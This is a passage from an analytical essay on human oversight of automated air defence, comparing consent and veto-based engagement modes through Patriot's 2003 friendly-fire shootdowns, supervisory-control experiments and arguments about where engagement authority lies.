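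Capacity is also the wrong measure for a veto if it counts only vehicles that keep working. A battery that ignored its operator could engage any number of targets, so by this measure its operator would have unlimited capacity. Control depends on how many decisions an operator can check properly, and none of the studies counted that. Management by exception probably does raise the number of engagements per operator, but the experiments give no reason to think it raises the number she has judged.

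### When the machine is usually right

R. D. Dunlap's work on combat drones, presented in 2006 and summarised by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, is the most direct evidence that consent can become perfunctory, as Billings feared. The automation proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept the plan, reject it or submit another. Dunlap tested four, six and eight drones. Operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects they should have left alone. Dunlap kept management by consent but limited each operator to four drones.

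In earlier laboratory work on time-critical decisions, Cummings (2004) found that people were still likely to approve a computer's recommendations when the system was unreliable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues use this finding to explain why Patriot crews did not veto mistaken engagements in Iraq.

Operators do sometimes check what automation suggests. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of experiments for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In the first, participants planned routes for one or three drones with different amounts of help. They took longer with the most automated version because they verified suggestions from an imperfect aid. Management by consent is meant to encourage such checking, but the checking took up time that the automation was meant to save. An operator working against a timer may not be able to check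 properly and still answer in time.

A veto has a further weakness because a wrong launch goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Olson's review concludes that cockpit automation has generally led pilots to take fewer wrong actions but fail to act more often. It also cites basic research finding that people monitor poorly and often miss critical events, and flight simulator studies in which pilots who had handed a task to automation did not watch it closely enough to detect problems. Operators with too little to do get bored and monitor less well, while overloaded operators concentrate on a few prominent signals and ignore the rest. An air defence crew may go from one state to the other within a minute.

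This makes it likely, though not certain, that management by exception lowers the detection of errors. Olson also cites studies of instrument approaches in which automation improved the detection of failures, provided it reduced the pilots' workload without removing information about what the system was doing. The MIT experiment was much too small to settle whether operators freed from routine approvals spend the time on doubtful cases.

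Ruff and Calhoun's later experiments bear on the idea of varying the default by type of target. Participants had to assign new tasks to drones and then change the drones' routes. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Performance was also better with similar levels in a follow-up with a heavier workload. Ruff and Calhoun attributed the difference to mode errors, in which the operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. For example, an operator who thinks that silence means "hold" when it means "fire" may not realize that she needs to use her veto. Nobody was choosing whether to shoot in these tests, so they do not rule out mixed defaults, but they do show that mixing levels of automation can make operators perform worse.

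A better aid can reduce the number of wrong shots even if it leads operators to check less carefully. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and an operator who reviews them all catches half, so 10 wrong shots go ahead. Engineers then improve the software until only 5 proposals are wrong, but the operator becomes so used to approving that she catches only a tenth of them. An average of 4.5 wrong shots now go ahead, although her approval adds almost nothing to the system's safety. If an enemy finds a way to fool the software, or its identification equipment fails, the number of wrong proposals may jump while her habit of approving remains.

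All these aids are old. They planned routes, arranged schedules and proposed targets, but an operator could not question them about their reasons as she could question a current AI system. An explanation might help her find a mistake or make a wrong proposal more convincing, and these experiments don't show which.

To get reliable numbers for the earlier comparison of wrong shots and missed targets, researchers would have to measure how often the same kind of operator catches mistakes under consent and under exception, at a realistic error rate. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a catch rate of 50 percent from one of 30 percent takes about 93 wrong proposals under each arrangement. If one proposal in fifty is wrong, each arrangement needs about 4,650 proposals, or nearly 26 hours of continuous work at 20 seconds per proposal. Experimenters can shorten this by making mistakes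 more common, as Olson and Sarter did when they put a conflict into every descent, but participants then no longer experience the long run of correct proposals that leads people to stop checking.

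## The Patriot air defence system in its two engagement modes

Combat provides far fewer cases than such an experiment would need. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries fought eleven engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is still useful to study because the same crew in the same van can work by consent or by exception, depending on a switch setting.

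### What the switch does

A Patriot battery's crew fights from the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter with two consoles and a communications position. The Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual from the system's early years, describes two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operators select and engage targets that the system has detected and processed. In automatic mode, the system selects and engages targets while the operators mainly monitor it and can override it. Crews picked the mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

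Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's two engagement modes in *Patriot Wars*, an account of more than 35 years of work around the system. In semi-automatic mode, which is management by consent (level 5 on Sheridan's scale), Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, which is management by exception (level 6), it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

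Two other settings are easy to confuse with the engagement mode. Identification has its own automatic and manual modes, so a crew could approve every shot while software alone decided what was hostile. Commanders also set a firing rule, as UPI explained during the 2003 war. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft that the system positively identifies as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. These rules limit which targets a crew may engage, but what happens if the crew does nothing depends on the engagement mode. In principle, a battery could be under "weapons hold" and in automatic engagement mode at the same time.

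### Logic from a nuclear-war defence

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic for the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational US anti-missile system, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled the battle. This was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" there, meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual cases.

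Before the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, some officers wanted automatic mode to be the preferred one. Hawley worked on studies that supported the opposite view, at least for engaging aircraft, and under the first tactical guidance, crews were not to use automatic mode. It stayed in the software because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergency.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds, after upgrades from 1988 onwards had given Patriot a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that they had to, since he considers such engagements too complex and too fast for a person to approve each one. But he objects to the Army's conclusion that the automatic mode deserved trust in general. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. According to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified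 before shootdown*, the military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 percent, but congressional auditors later credited Patriot with no more than 4 of 47 Scuds.

Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, an early version of the primer he later published with Mares and Giammanco. His warning had no effect, and in the following years the Army assigned less experienced soldiers to its Patriot crews and gave them less training.

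### The Tornado

In 2003, Patriot's main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting in thirty days of fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board estimated that the 60 or so deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could lead to one being shot down.

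The first came shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, as two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which gives the British inquiry's findings, reports that the second Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq.

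The crew of a nearby battery, on watch for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming at them. Their equipment sent the track an encrypted identification query and received no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Every coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery, and they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They engaged the track in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

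The inquiry found eight contributory factors, including the crew's training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

### Approved, or not vetoed?

That last finding makes the battery's mode important, because a hesitant operator would probably have saved the Tornado by doing nothing under management by consent, but would have had to press a button to save it under management by exception.

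The Ministry of Defence did not name the mode, but it wrote that the crew "launched the missile" and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, which suggests that they approved the shot. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that the crew "fired". A British defence source blamed "human intervention and technical failure", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2004). The minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft and engaged it, which could describe either mode.

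Other evidence suggests that Patriot was used in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board described its operating protocol in Iraq as largely automatic. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode and writes that commanders found a way to keep batteries in it after the Tornado was shot down. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this is not evidence of automatic mode, because the British inquiry used "autonomous" for a battery working without its normal links to headquarters.

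On balance, the official wording suggests that the crew approved the shot. The accounts would be consistent if the battery was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles and the crew had to authorise any other engagement. Hawley mentions such a ballistic-missile setting in the second shootdown, but nobody has confirmed it for the first.

The sources also disagree about the time for the engagement decision. The British figure is about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking account of the people who will use its equipment.) The two sources may have measured from different moments, perhaps when the track appeared and when the system classified it, but neither explains its figure. The case for a five-second legal minimum relies on the shorter figure.

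If the crew had a minute, they had time to think but little information to base a decision on. They could have tried the radio relay or watched the track for a change of course, but their training discouraged waiting. If they had ten seconds, even a well-trained crew could hardly have done either. A longer window would help a crew with ten seconds much more than a crew with a minute.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

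After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They could have ordered batteries into semi-automatic mode, but Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles. Instead, they told batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, tracking and classifying, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The two settings combined like this:

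| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator halts it |

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Patriot units were protecting the US 3rd Infantry Division near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. Two batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile to the command centre above them. In Hawley's account, the tactical director there, who controlled the battalion's fire, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

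According to US Central Command's summary, as NBC News Clone reported it, two interceptors launched. White saw them and tried to evade them. His father later said the interceptors destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds.

The standby order was an improvised form of consent, since nothing could launch without a human act. The flaw was that lifting standby required the director to decide whether the launchers should be ready, not whether to engage a target. In automatic mode, his order to ready them also released any engagement the software had waiting. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers, but firing would still have required approval. After his order, the system would fire unless someone intervened, where before it had held fire by default, and nothing in the order's wording reflected that change.

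The director was also giving orders from the battalion's command post, while the mode was set in the batteries' own vans. A Patriot battalion normally has six batteries, so a director may have to remember six settings that he did not choose. Ruff and Calhoun saw the same mode error in their drone experiments, but here it involved live missiles. A hold on the individual track, like the one the US display standard provides for, would have been safer, because the operator has to decide about that track to lift it.

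Other accounts describe a more deliberate shot. In Central Command's version, the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly and ordered the battery to "launch status", though the staff violated the procedures for doing so. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes an operator who fired after receiving approval. If the director meant to fire, he consented on the basis of false information, as in the *Vincennes* case. If Hawley is right, the director gave consent without knowing it. Hawley had closer access to the investigators than the journalists did, and his version explains how an order about launchers could lead to a launch, but it is a single account of what someone else intended.

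Accounts also disagree about the track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at both batteries and the command centre mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley's 2007 report also describes the jet as misclassified. Ten years later, he instead attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and said there had been no missile. In this account, the interceptor flew to the predicted place, switched on its own seeker and picked up the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. If so, the crews needed to check whether the track was a real object, because checking whether it was friendly would not have helped.

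An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley considered this hindsight, and the timing supports him. If White's father was right, the interceptors reached White less than ten seconds after he saw them. A director who had meant only to get ready would have had to realise that he had started an engagement before he could terminate it.

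The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controlling authority. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* adds that commanders prohibited crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. This was real management by consent, but approval was often too slow to be practical against ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

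### How often the system was wrong

The eleven engagements allow a rough version of the earlier break-even calculation. If Patriot proposed only these engagements, 2 of its 11 proposals were wrong and the break-even ratio is 4.5. Consent would then be the better default if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as missing a ballistic missile.

The true ratio was probably lower, because this count leaves out false alarms that crews rejected. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter Robert Riggs spent the war with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. If crews had rejected nine such alarms, for example, 11 of 20 proposals would have been wrong, and the ratio would fall to about 0.8.

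Of the ten tracks that Patriot labelled as ballistic missiles before an engagement, nine were ballistic missiles and the tenth was the F/A-18. The only track it labelled as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is almost no evidence, but it agrees with the British finding that the criteria were too broad. A battery that fired by default at ballistic missiles and held fire by default on anti-radiation missiles would probably have spared the Tornado if the battery's crew had hesitated, but it would still have shot down the F/A-18.

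### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Neither the question nor the shootdowns surprised Hawley, because laboratory studies had long suggested that people struggle to stay alert when they monitor a system for long periods.

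He attributes part of the problem to the system's design, describing the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence the logic during an engagement. In practice, commanders who wanted a say in each engagement found no suitable way to have one through the software, so they used the standby order to hold back the launchers.

Hawley blames the Army's habits at least as much. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not cover it. Instructors taught crews to fight an air battle by repeating drills, much as they taught them to set up the equipment. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this approach and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced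 people in the key positions. In Hawley's view, the crews of 2003 did what the Army had taught them, including trusting the system without question.

He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. US policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he has seen officials treat the requirement as met when there was little more than someone sitting at the console. By the earlier formulas, consent and exception produce the same number of wrong shots if the operator answers every proposal but never catches a wrong one.

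The Defense Science Board agreed that operators needed more involvement and control, but listed that shortfall third. The first was the encrypted identification system, which had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many exercises, and the second was the lack of shared information between Patriot and other air defence systems. Hawley had been warning about training and automation for a decade, but the board's ranking suggests that other problems mattered at least as much. A better-trained crew would still have received no reply when it queried the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that access to the wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, and training alone cannot provide that access.

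Soldiers who work with Patriot also see the problem somewhat differently. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, poor awareness of its current mode 4.3, and automation bias 3.0, the second lowest. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias than the others were.

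The low score for automation bias might mean that the Army had learned to distrust its software, or that people who over-trust a system don't notice they are doing so. The groups were too small to test either explanation. But the top-ranked problem supports Hawley, because an operator who doesn't understand why the system labelled a track can do little except trust the label or reject it on instinct.

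### When Hawley would use the automatic mode

Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because operators who insist on approving each shot, or who keep interrupting the automation, may be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive together. He regards such under-trust as the opposite error to the over-trust of 2003.

A Patriot battery can have eight launchers, each with four of the original missiles. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) gives a reported limit of nine missiles under guidance at once. An operator who needs 20 seconds to judge each engagement would take three minutes to judge nine, which would be too slow against ballistic missiles.

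Nothing like this happened in Iraq, where nine missiles came in thirty days. The Defense Science Board described the largely automatic protocol as suited to heavy missile attacks and a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Speed is a separate argument for automatic engagement, because even a single ballistic missile can arrive too quickly for anyone to approve the shot. That was also true in 2003, and it justifies an automatic setting for ballistic missiles provided that the ballistic-missile label is reliable, which it was not on 2 April.

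### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions. Instructors covered incidents like those in Iraq and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. The Army also tested a new software package and a Fire Coordination Center, which would move the decision to fire from two people in a battery's van to a larger team at the battalion command post.

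The model for this team was the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. An Aegis centre has more people and more information than a Patriot van, but the crew in the *Vincennes*'s centre still mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. Additional people can catch a mistake, but they can also pass it along. The crew of the Fire Coordination Center also had to show that they could decide quickly enough.

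In the 2006 test of these changes, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent". Instructors had completed the scheduled training for the test, but crews had not reached the required performance. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the current standard provided. Even so, these problems were largely ignored in the request to release the software to units.

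By 2017, Hawley saw only partial progress. The Army had not substantially lengthened its training, and had added most of the new material to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held engagement authority for any Patriot shot. The 15 operators in Drzymala and colleagues' later study averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the trainers, which is at least consistent with Hawley's complaint about rapid turnover.

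### Other systems and recent incidents

Patriot's modes are unusually well documented. Watts and Bode used open sources to compile their catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated, and they warn that manufacturers' and governments' descriptions can be vague or contradictory. Thales advertises its Goalkeeper naval gun as performing everything from surveillance to destruction automatically, with a reported response time of five to six seconds. The Russian AK-630M naval gun reportedly needs no human supervision, though people can direct it. Israel's Iron Dome can reportedly work in automatic or manual mode, but the US Defense Department has presented it as always having a person in the loop. Watts and Bode say the operator of the French Crotale NG has only a time-restricted veto, but the passage they quote in support is about overriding the system's choice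 of sensor, not stopping a shot. Even for Patriot, they quote two descriptions that each fit only one mode. In one, a person must make the final launch decision, and in the other, an operator can only override the automation.

US and other forces have launched many Patriot interceptors in recent combat, but there is little information about which modes they used. In June 2025, a small crew stayed behind to defend Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* (2025) reported General Dan Caine's statement that this was the largest single launch of Patriot interceptors by US forces. Hawley would use the automatic mode in a similar situation, but the article does not identify the mode used.

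The Navy's inquiry into the *Gettysburg*, which fired on two friendly jets in December 2024, is more detailed. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reported that investigators blamed, among other things, a lack of integrated training between the ship and its strike group. The Marine Corps Times quoted their finding that the battle watch captain "did not negate an engagement". This wording fits management by exception, at least among the people on board, but it does not show whether the ship's weapon system needed someone to authorise the launch.

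In the largest and least clear of the recent incidents, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences but did not name the weapon or its engagement mode. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. But AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cited reports that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reported that Iranian pilots also said on state television in June that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the jets, in the confusion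 caused by the pilots' own raid.

Patriot's modes could have played a part in the loss only if a Patriot battery fired, rather than a fighter pilot. In that case, investigators would have to disclose the battery's mode before outsiders could tell whether its crew had approved three mistaken shots or failed to stop them.

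## Whether a veto window leaves authority with the operator

If a Patriot battery shot down the three F-15Es over Kuwait, its engagement mode bears on who decided to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the crew did. In automatic mode, the usual answer is still the crew, because it had a way to stop the launch and didn't use it. An argument against that answer runs as follows:

1. Whoever's act or decision is sufficient for an engagement holds authority over it.
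2. With a default-to-act timeout, the system's decision is sufficient when nobody objects.
3. In many realistic cases, nobody can form an objection in time.
4. In those cases, therefore, the system holds the authority, whatever the procedure says.

The system "decides" only in the sense that its software compares a track with its criteria and issues a firing command, so the argument doesn't depend on machines having judgement or intentions. The conclusion follows from the premises, but there is a serious objection to each premise, and the first needs rewriting.

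### What a commander keeps after delegating

A commander who lets a lieutenant decide when to fire is still in command. She can narrow or withdraw the permission, and she answers for the result. Because the lieutenant's order is sufficient for a launch, premise 1 seems to imply that he has authority that still belongs to her. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) relies on this feature of command to keep people responsible for how a force uses its technology without requiring constant direct control.

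Premise 1 also has a simpler fault. Engagement authority is a right, and someone can do something sufficient to cause a launch without having that right, as an intruder would by climbing into the van and pressing the fire button.

A better version is that whoever is permitted to fire at a target without a further act by anyone else exercises engagement authority over it. This excludes the intruder but includes the lieutenant. It also includes a battery in automatic mode, because its commander has permitted it to launch based on its own labels.

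Delegation is no objection to this version, because the lieutenant got his authority by delegation. The commander can still take it back, but if the lieutenant fires at a helicopter she has never heard of, he made that decision. Very narrow orders are an exception. If she points out a helicopter and tells him to fire when it crosses the river, she has chosen the target and he only has to watch for the crossing. Software could do that job without taking over any significant authority.

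The comparison with a lieutenant is too favourable to the battery, because a lieutenant can ask what his commander meant, refuse an order that makes no sense, and be tried in court afterwards. When she delegates to software, she gives up the decision and has nobody to share the responsibility with. The part of premise 1 that still holds is that the system exercises authority people have lent to it. That is less alarming than a machine seizing control, but no person decided to fire at this particular object.

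### Who chose the mode, and who started the engagement

The objection to premise 2 is that the system's decision is never sufficient by itself. Someone first had to put the battery in automatic mode, so the engagement is still operator-invoked, though indirectly.

Asking whether a veto window leaves authority with the operator combines two questions that engineers have reason to keep separate. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) distinguishes the level of automation from allocation authority, which, read literally, is the right to decide how person and computer divide the work, and so which mode applies. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses a similar term, "invocation authority", which can lie with the operator, the computer, or both through mutual suggestion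 and approval.

The mode and the engagement can each be operator-invoked or system-invoked, which gives four combinations:

| | Operator starts the engagement | System starts the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator starts the mode | A crew selects semi-automatic mode and approves each shot | A crew selects automatic mode, and the battery fires at what it labels hostile |
| System starts the mode | A battery detects a fault in its identification equipment and from then on fires only with approval | A battery counts twenty tracks and from then on fires without approval |

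The person who selected the mode may not be on duty when the weapon fires. If one crew switches a battery to automatic on Monday under standing orders, and it fires on Thursday with another crew at the consoles, Monday's crew selected the mode, but nobody decided to start the engagement. A single button press can make that difference, as in the Aegis modes that Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation*. In the "automatic special" mode, the whole weapon-delivery process is automatic except that an operator must press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the ship's defences act without that press. An officer may have selected either mode, but only "automatic special" leaves the start of each engagement to a person.

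A model of driving makes premise 2 more exact. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. Her car's computer can either warn her or brake by itself. The chances of preventing a crash are:

with a warning = P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer notices she isn't braking) × P(she responds)

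with automatic braking = P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer notices she isn't braking)

If these probabilities are, say, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning prevents 75 percent of crashes and automatic braking 94 percent. Automatic braking does better because it doesn't depend on the driver's response, but that also means she can't prevent the computer's mistakes by responding correctly. If the road is safe and she rightly does nothing, the car brakes whenever the computer mistakes safety for danger and correctly notices that she isn't braking, because it treats her inaction as a failure to react.

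For a battery with a veto window, the corresponding chance of firing at a friendly aircraft is:

P(system labels it hostile and proposes to fire) × P(nobody objects in time)

As the second factor approaches 1, the aircraft's survival comes to depend only on the system's label. The choice of mode doesn't appear in the formula because it was the same for every aircraft that flew past that day. Whoever chose the mode decided what kinds of object the battery would fire at and is responsible for that decision, but did not decide to fire at this particular aircraft.

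### Long windows and operators who do veto

Premise 3 is partly a claim about numbers, and some of the numbers count against it. In the MIT strike experiment, the group with a thirty-second veto correctly called off 13 attacks. Outside warfare, a default-to-act timeout can leave the veto holder with a great deal of power. If the US president neither signs nor returns a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law if Congress is in session. He still has a say over the bills he leaves unsigned, because ten days and a large staff give him ample opportunity to object.

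Inagaki's view is therefore too strict. He holds that people keep final authority up to level 5 of Sheridan's scale, where the computer needs their approval to act, and that level 6, where it acts unless they veto it in time, violates the principle of human authority. But level 6 includes veto windows of ten days as well as two seconds.

The argument needs only "many" cases, however, and its conclusion applies only to those. With the illustrative review times used earlier, the system would decide alone in 83 cases out of 100 if the window is five seconds long, and in 3 out of 100 if it is twenty. A statement that "the operator retains authority" therefore means little without an estimate of how often the system would decide alone.

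Whether an operator has time to form an objection also depends on how good a reason she needs. She can press a stop button within a second or two, so she could veto every proposal by reflex and keep the battery from firing, but she would not be judging any of them. A reasoned objection takes longer, and a short window can leave too little time for one. At the airfield, thirty seconds was too short for the operator to prove that the object was friendly, but long enough for her to doubt that it was hostile. She has real authority in those thirty seconds if her orders allow a veto on reasonable doubt, but almost none if they require proof. A commander can therefore enlarge or shrink an operator's authority by changing the standard for a veto, even if the window stays the same length.

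With these corrections, the argument supports a narrower conclusion. When nobody could reach a reasoned objection before the last moment for stopping an engagement, the system exercised the engagement authority, temporarily delegated by whoever put it in that mode. Inagaki and Sheridan accept that when a machine takes over on its own judgement, the human is not in command, "at least for a while", but argue that such takeovers may be indispensable for safety.

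### Silence and absence

An operator who watches the countdown, checks the track, agrees that it is a missile and leaves the stop button alone has authorised the engagement, even though the system started it. Silence can authorise an action if the silent person knows what is about to happen, could prevent it, and understands that her silence will count as approval. This operator meets all three conditions.

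The interceptor would have launched at the same second if the operator had left the room, so her agreement had no effect on the launch. Her share in the decision came from being ready to veto, and the battery's log won't show whether she was. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a car can easily detect whether its driver is braking. A battery has no comparable signal for silent agreement, so it cannot distinguish an operator who silently agrees from one who is looking at another screen.

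If the operator has fainted, she has authorised nothing, and the system has decided alone. Whether it should have is a separate question. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is near. The computer does not intervene if she pulls up hard, but if she doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear. This is also level 6, and it seems reasonable, because a pilot who has blacked out almost certainly doesn't want to hit the ground, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm.

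If a ballistic missile is falling on a city and no friendly aircraft are nearby, it is fairly safe to assume that an unconscious operator would have wanted the system to intercept it. If the track looks like an aircraft, her decision would have depended on evidence she never saw, and a wrong guess could kill other people. The system has the authority to fire in both cases, but the reasons for lending it that authority are much stronger in the missile case.

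User acceptance is a poor guide to who has authority. Inagaki and Sheridan report simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people mind less when a machine does what they failed to do than when it stops them from doing what they want. A weapon system that fires when the operator doesn't respond before the timeout is like the automatic braking, so operators may find it helpful and hardly notice that they have given up any authority.

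### When the system changes its own mode

Some designs let the system take over without an operator choosing the mode. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes a design for naval combat systems in which work shifts to the machine when a critical event occurs, such as a hostile missile coming within a set distance before the crew has engaged it. At the highest level of automation, SYSTEM, the machine has entire responsibility for certain tasks. At the next level down, VETO, it has the same responsibility but alerts the crew, who can intervene. These designers therefore agree with critics of veto systems about who holds authority.

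The objection that "the operator chose the mode" fails here, at least for the operator on duty, because the system invoked both the mode and the engagement using a trigger that people chose perhaps years earlier. De Greef and Arciszewski intend the trigger as a safety net for a crew that has missed something, but they acknowledge that the crew may instead be postponing a decision with far-reaching consequences. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* held fire at 20 miles because he lacked supporting evidence. If his ship's system had labelled the airliner a hostile missile, a trigger set at that range would have activated as if he had missed the threat.

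There is still a good case for such triggers. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's point that people who most need an automated aid are likely to have few resources left for dealing with it. An overloaded crew may be too busy to switch on the mode that would relieve it. Inagaki also cites an experiment in which, when workload could rise abruptly, automation helped more if the computer switched it on than if people did, and another in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation when they should have. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an overall efficiency effect of 60 percent in a test of adaptive automation with eight naval officers in a realistic command centre. These results concern how well the work gets done, and a crew can become more efficient because it is deciding less.

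The main danger is that the crew won't notice the change from consent to exception. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, report that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often miss them. An operator who misses this one may stay silent about a doubtful track, and her silence can't count as authorisation because she believes it means no. It is hardest to maintain that the operator has authority in this case.

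*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) describes a compromise in which people control the division of work except in special circumstances, such as hard time constraints, when the automation may change it. This might work well for a swarm of survey drones, but hard time constraints are common in air defence combat, so the special circumstances could cover most of the engagements in which authority matters.

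Authority can also shift without any change of mode. The operator in the earlier example has time to review only two of the missiles that arrive together. She can decide on every track if there are two, but if there are twenty, eighteen are left to the automatic system. Investigators would find no moment at which she handed those eighteen over. Whoever left the battery in automatic mode approved the handover in advance, perhaps without anticipating so many tracks.

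De Greef and Arciszewski would make the transfer explicit, with the machine taking over tracks as the load grows and returning some as it falls. An operator could then at least know which tracks were still hers. But O'Hara and Higgins warn that when conditions hover around a threshold, the division of work may change every few seconds, and she could again become unsure which tracks are hers.

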